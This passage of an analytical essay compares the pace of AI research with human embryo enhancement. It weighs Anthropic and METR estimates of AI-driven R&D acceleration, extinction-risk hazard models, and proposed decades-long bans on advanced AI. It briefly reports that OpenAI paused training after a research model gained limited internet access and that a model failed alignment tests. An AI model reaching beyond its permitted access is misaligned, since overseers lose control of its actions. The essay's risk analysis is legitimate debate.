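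IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led", one step below full autonomy, means that Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No category reached full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work.

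The main weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Its share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74).

METR separately estimated the speed using about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent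 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even the low end of that range would mean that self-reinforcing improvement in AI has started. Enhanced people could not make a comparable contribution until about 35 years after the first of them were born.

### Eighty-three doublings in one childhood

If a doubling takes 3.6 months, 83 doublings fit into the 25 years a person needs to become a skilled adult (25 × 12 / 3.6). The table compares this with slower and faster AI intervals and two of the biological cycles from earlier sections.

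| Interval | Length | Complete intervals in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon to Gemini 4 Neon | 3 weeks | 434 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 months | 120 |
| Doubling of the time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 83 |
| Doubling of the time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 42 |
| One major AI advance a year (assumed) | 12 months | 25 |
| One round of embryo selection in a dish | 9 to 16 months | 18 to 33 |
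| Enhanced people grow up and improve the method | 35 years | 0 |

The 83 doublings represent opportunities for developers to build something, see how it performs and correct the next version while one group of children grows up. They are not a forecast, because they would turn a 27-hour horizon into one about two trillion times the age of the universe, and no such task exists. The trend will slow long before then, or the measure will stop being meaningful. If Naam is right and the true interval is several times longer, developers would still have a dozen or more of these opportunities.

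Selection in a dish would complete about one round a year, the same pace as an AI industry that made one major advance a year. But AI developers can test the result of each round before starting the next, whereas the laboratory would have to choose embryos for 25 years before any had grown into a skilled adult.

### Copying a model and teaching a person

Once a model is trained, its developer can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with all the skills of the original. People cannot pass on an education this way. If one enhanced child becomes an excellent biologist at 25, the next child still needs teachers, books and another 25 years.

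The difference is largest when a new generation replaces an old one. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and planned to offer it to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users over the following days. In the earlier workforce example, where every newborn was enhanced from year 0, enhanced people took 42 years to make up about half of the workforce and 65 years to make up all of it.

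Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast the number of running AI copies could grow. Computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same computers run about ten times as many copies each year at a given level of ability. Together these would multiply the number of copies by 25 a year, doubling it every two and a half months. Human research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 18 years.

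Running more copies of a model does not produce proportionally more research, because copies with the same training tend to make the same mistakes and many problems don't divide into pieces that thousands of workers can solve simultaneously. METR compares a model's performance on METR's tasks to that of a new hire or an outside contractor, who knows the field but not the project. A developer can copy the model's skill immediately, but someone still has to supply the background that an experienced colleague would already have.

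Mistakes are also easier to undo in software. A company can withdraw a faulty model, retrain it or return to the previous version, whereas a child with a harmful genetic edit has to live with it.

### What slows AI development

Every copy of an AI system needs chips, which take factories to make and data centres and electricity to run. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia. Forethought expected the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources, probably within a decade.

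Better methods can replace some of this hardware. Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in ability has come from better methods rather than bigger training runs, although computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Research on new methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to train models to see whether a method works.

Large training runs can last for months, but developers can track progress during a run by measuring how well the model predicts text. Kaplan notes that they can use this measure to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. They can't use it to tell how the model will behave after reinforcement learning, so they still have to test the finished product.

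Safety problems caused the most visible delays of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters reported that the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the following month.

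The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a quarter of one 3.6-month doubling. Future delays could be much longer. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Under such a rule, progress in safety research would set the pace, and nobody knows how long each step would take. These waits depend on decisions and engineering, which people can change, but no decision by a company or government can make a child grow up in five years.

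### Could AI shorten the biological waits?

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He acknowledged that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, so some experiments will take a certain time however clever the scientist is. Forethought similarly expects AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology far more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

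Since then, AI has improved some laboratory methods directly. In August 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised model had redesigned two of the proteins that turn adult cells into stem cells. Certain stem-cell marker genes were more than 50 times as active in cells given the new versions as in cells given the natural proteins. In December 2025, OpenAI and Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient.

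The stem-cell result could help infertile patients who want IVG, but it would not shorten the cycle of repeated selection, because that cycle takes its stem cells from embryos. The same kind of model might help more if it could redesign the signals that guide human germ cells through the months before meiosis.

AI can save time in a laboratory by planning faster or by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose a team needs ten experiments in a row on human egg precursors, each lasting four months and followed by a month of analysis and planning. The project takes 50 months. If AI cut the analysis and planning time to zero, it would take 40. If AI also chose experiments so well that five were enough, it would take 20. Robots could run hundreds of variations side by side, but each batch would still take four months.

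The next table applies this to a whole programme. It assumes that completing human IVG would take another ten years without AI and one year with it. One year is very generous, because each experiment takes four months. The selection figures are the midpoints of the earlier estimates, and the faster figure depends on AI helping to fix the defects in the quick method of starting meiosis.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
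|---|---|---|
| Research to complete human IVG | 10 years | 1 year |
| Tests in macaques | 5 | 5 |
| First trial, with children followed to age five | 6 | 6 |
| Five rounds of selection | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Growing up and schooling | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **51.3** | **41.1** |

A tenfold speed-up in research would shorten the whole programme by only a fifth. The macaque tests and the trial take 11 years in both columns because the animals and children have to grow. AI might find early warning signs in an embryo's cells that would let regulators shorten the follow-up, but they could trust those signs only after someone had checked them against children who had already grown up. This delay also limits training AI for the work, because reinforcement learning needs many quick results and each child's health provides only one, after years of waiting.

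AI tutors might shorten the time in the last row by a few years, but nothing in the laboratory results suggests a way to speed up childhood itself.

Reducing the research stage of a 35-year loop from ten years to one would still leave 26 years, almost all of it spent growing up. AI could have a larger effect by doing the research that enhanced people were supposed to do, because nobody would have to wait for enhanced scientists before improving the method. Better versions of the method could then appear every year, but each child born with their help would still take about 25 years to become a skilled adult.

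## Holding AI back while an enhanced generation grows up

If AI keeps improving at close to its current speed, it will overtake today's researchers long before any enhanced children have grown up. Some people who fear that outcome want governments to halt the development of advanced AI and use the time to raise more capable people. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) with current methods would cause human extinction.

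### What the time would be for

Yudkowsky and Soares want more capable people mainly to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making a superintelligence that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. They think that the problem is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely sounds right. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, they suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice their own errors well enough to succeed on the first attempt. They call enhancement the most promising of several projects for the years after a shutdown, though they are very uncertain whether it would work.

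AI development would have to halt first, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares write of enhancement that "It's not a plan that can run alongside AI development," and they do not offer it as a way to survive 2028 or 2032.

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. He also calls a pause a top priority, but asks what people would do with it. He compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. Enhanced people might solve alignment, find ways to keep a ban in force, or develop better methods of enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he adds that millions of very able people curing diseases would weaken the main public argument for building AGI, that it would bring such benefits sooner.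 That effect would mostly have to wait until those people had grown up, and he doubts that the prospect alone would slow AI much.

### The value of being ready ten years sooner

Benson-Tilsen's argument for starting now uses a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens within the next year, given that it has not happened yet. If AGI has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it has not arrived by year t is (1 − h)^t. Suppose that AGI would destroy humanity, and that enhanced people would end the danger as soon as they were ready. Having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then lowers the risk by the chance that AGI arrives between those years:

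(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

At a 5 percent annual hazard, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived is 12.9 percent at year 40 and 7.7 percent at year 50, so waiting 40 years instead of 50 raises that chance by 5.2 percentage points. At 10 percent, the chances are 1.5 and 0.5 percent, and the gain is about 1 point.

Both gains would be smaller if AGI might turn out well anyway. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). At that level of risk, the gains fall to about 0.5 and 0.1 points, and they fall further if the enhanced people might fail. Even a tenth of a point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 8 million expected deaths.

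Benson-Tilsen's more detailed model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), includes the wait for children to grow up. It assumes that the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for 20 years after the method is ready, and then need ten successive stages of research averaging two years each. At a 5 percent hazard, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points. He acknowledges that the model is arguably optimistic about the enhanced people's success, and that speeding up the method by five years may not be possible.

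The benefit shrinks the longer people take to grow up. Each additional year multiplies the benefit by 0.95, so if people need 25 years instead of 20 to become skilled adults, it falls from 2.3 points to 1.8.

### Rerunning the numbers with the forecasts of November 2026

Several prominent forecasts now imply hazards far above 10 percent a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The forecast covers about 14 months, so it implies a hazard of 31 to 60 percent a year.

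In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent. That implies a chance of at least about 47 percent per year. Minimal AGI is not quite the same threshold as Benson-Tilsen's, which is AI capable of taking over the world soon after its creation.

Other forecasts are similarly short. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but that there are many sceptics.

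At a constant hazard of 31 percent a year, being ready in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the risk by about one in three million. At 47 percent, the reduction is about one in 100 billion. If the hazard stayed constant at either level, enhancement without a ban would be pointless.

But a forecast for the next 14 months is weak evidence about the hazard in year 40. If AGI had not arrived by 2040, forecasters would conclude that they had misjudged the problem and would lower their estimates. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is 45 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance that AI research still lacks some essential idea and the hazard is only 3 percent. The chance of AGI before 2028 is then 45 percent, well within the AI Futures Project's range. But the ten-year head start is worth 0.8 points, over 20,000 times as much as at a constant 31 percent. Almost all of that comes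 from the slow case, so the value of enhancement without a ban depends on how likely the short forecasts are to be badly wrong.

Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to think they might be. He argues that AI models learned most of their skills by copying human work, that they need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and that faster programming does not speed up the most important research. He sees no good case for being more than 80 percent confident of AGI within 15 years. His point about programming is now harder to defend, because Lifland and colleagues base their new forecast mainly on METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up a leading company's overall progress.

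GeneSmith, a pseudonymous advocate of embryo editing, is less hopeful than Benson-Tilsen and thinks that, on the current path, there is an over 90 percent chance that AGI arrives before the children grow up. Over 25 years, that implies an average hazard of at least 9 percent a year. GeneSmith thinks embryo editing would matter most if a war or an AI disaster destroyed most of the world's chip factories. Editing could continue afterward because it needs only ordinary laboratories.

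### A ban that holds for 30 or 60 years

A ban would do more than any plausible speed-up in biology to raise the chance that enhanced people are ready before AGI arrives. The table shows this chance, assuming that a ban prevents AGI completely while it lasts and that the hazard then returns to its old level.

| Yearly hazard without a ban | No ban, ready in year 40 | No ban, ready in year 50 | 30-year ban, ready in year 40 | 30-year ban, ready in year 50 |
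|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 31% | about 0% | about 0% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| 47% | about 0% | about 0% | 0.17% | about 0% |
| 60% | about 0% | about 0% | 0.01% | about 0% |

At a 5 percent hazard, being ready ten years sooner adds about 24 points with a 30-year ban, compared with 5 points without a ban. With a 60-year ban, enhanced people are ready before it ends in every case, so the only benefit of starting ten years earlier would be that they have 20 years to work under the ban instead of 10.

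Benson-Tilsen points out that bringing the solution forward by a year helps as much as extending the ban by a year. In this model, that holds whenever the ban ends before the enhanced people are ready, because only the gap between the two dates matters. Cutting a year from everyone's schooling would help by the same amount.

The table may be too optimistic about what happens when the ban ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that a hardware overhang could increase the risk from AI. If chips kept improving during the ban, developers could use far more computing power as soon as it ended, and the hazard could be higher than before.

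### Could a ban last that long?

A country that stopped developing AI alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. They therefore propose a worldwide agreement, led by those two countries, that could last for decades.

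The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check how owners used their chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones.

Limits on computing power would not be enough for a ban that lasts a generation, because training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After ten years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only 1.7 × 10^21, too few to require approval. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on AI methods, enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to monitor than data centres,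 since a few people can do some of it without many chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Even willing governments might not be able to keep the agreement for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Each country's stock of computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six months after two years. Each side therefore has less time to respond, and deterring cheating requires more and more monitoring.

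In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the value of cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, about a tenth of the 25 years a child needs to become a skilled adult. These numbers are illustrative. The limit comes from the growth in computing power, so a ban long enough to raise a generation would probably have to restrict chip production as well as chip use.

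Gan also describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040. Children born at its start would be five when it ended. Many people who would welcome a longer ban doubt that governments could stop reckless developers for even ten or twenty years.

Enhanced people could also make a ban harder to keep. Some might want to build AGI, and they would be better at it than anyone alive today. Benson-Tilsen accepts this risk but thinks that abler researchers would be more likely to understand the danger and stop. But Scher and colleagues quote several heads of AI companies who describe superintelligence as a grave threat while racing to build it, and explain this as a collective action problem in which each company expects the others to continue if it stops. More intelligence would not remove the incentive to keep racing, although it might help people design a better agreement.

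### Enhancing adults instead

Another response to forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon is to enhance adults instead of embryos. A commenter on *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, an online discussion, favours this because AI seems too close for anyone to raise a generation first. Adults could also consent to the risks, which an embryo can't, and trained researchers could start work as soon as the treatment took effect.

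Nobody has a proven method. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists a 2023 analysis in which Denecke and Korpan argued that editing genes in an adult's brain might significantly raise intelligence. It also lists speculations about connecting brains to computers.

Benson-Tilsen says he would probably switch to adult enhancement if somebody funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Otherwise he expects the research to take decades. Researchers have no data on treatments of the adult brain comparable to the genetic evidence from living people. They would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year, and then measure a change that might come only from practice at the tests. The adult brain is also much less flexible than a child's, and it is hard to reach through the skull and the blood–brain barrier, which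 keeps out most drugs.

These are good reasons to expect slow progress on adult enhancement, but adults don't have to grow up first. Even if parents could choose an enhanced embryo today, the child would take 25 years to become a scientist. An adult treatment that took 25 years to invent would produce enhanced scientists just as soon.

A less certain method can also be the better bet if it is faster. Suppose an adult treatment would be ready in 20 years and enhanced children in 40. At a 5 percent annual hazard, the adult treatment would be the better choice if it were at least 36 percent as likely to work. At 10 percent, it would need to be only 12 percent as likely. The sooner people expect AGI, the more reason they have to try an unproven adult method. But if that method also took 40 years, as Benson-Tilsen fears it might, it would be no faster.

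A critic responding to Benson-Tilsen's forum post *New cause area* would instead build a safe AI first and then use it to develop human enhancement. That would be much faster if it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its solution.

### What waiting costs people alive today

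If humanity gave up superintelligence permanently, enhancement would no longer need to arrive before it. Eight complete 35-year loops of self-reinforcing improvement would fit into 300 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

Bostrom objects that waiting is also deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate nearly 1.9 billion would die during a 30-year ban. A superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He compares launching one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

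In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97 percent (1 − 40 / 1,400).

That result compares launching now with never launching, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to wait until launching is safe. Suppose that a 30-year wait let enhanced people eliminate the risk. If people die at a constant 2.5 percent a year, which gives an average of 40 more years, 47 percent of those alive today would survive until the launch. Waiting would lengthen the average life only if launching now had more than a 51 percent chance of killing everyone.

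About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, so a death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the first few decades. At 0.75 percent, the threshold would be 18 percent. Because today's population will age, the threshold for a 30-year wait is somewhere between 18 percent and the figure for a 2.5 percent death rate. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that extinction is nearly certain should therefore prefer to wait even for selfish reasons, while somebody who puts the risk at 10 percent should not.

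These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed gain of more than a thousand years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, launching immediately would be better than never launching only if the risk was below 33 percent. Progress against ageing during the ban would reduce the number of deaths while waiting. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now.

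### Centuries of delay and the long future

Bostrom's calculation deliberately counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, a delay of centuries can be a small loss. For a civilisation that could last a million years, 300 years is 0.03 percent of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

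The larger drawback is that some other catastrophe could happen during those centuries. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the risk over 300 years would be 26 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, it would be 3 percent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others. Nobody can measure these yearly risks well enough to settle the question. A safe superintelligence might also lower them, and renouncing it permanently would give up that protection.

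Going slowly would make enhancement itself safer. With no deadline, parents could choose embryos once per generation, so a harmful side effect that appeared at age 25 would have reached only one generation. A laboratory running a round every year would have repeated the mistake about 25 times by then. But a laboratory programme could also pause for 27 years to test its first children as adults, which would add only 9 percent to a 300-year plan.

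Society would also have time to adapt to enhanced people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these people might try to seize power, but think the danger is manageable if the first ones are visibly altruistic, work in well-designed institutions and gain intelligence slowly. A human generation is long enough for others to notice if one of those conditions fails.

A permanent ban would need as much patience from governments. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current path creates more. A ban without an end date would prolong the agreement's risk. Every generation would have to choose to keep the ban, and if each had a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the ban would have a 31 percent chance of lasting 300 years.
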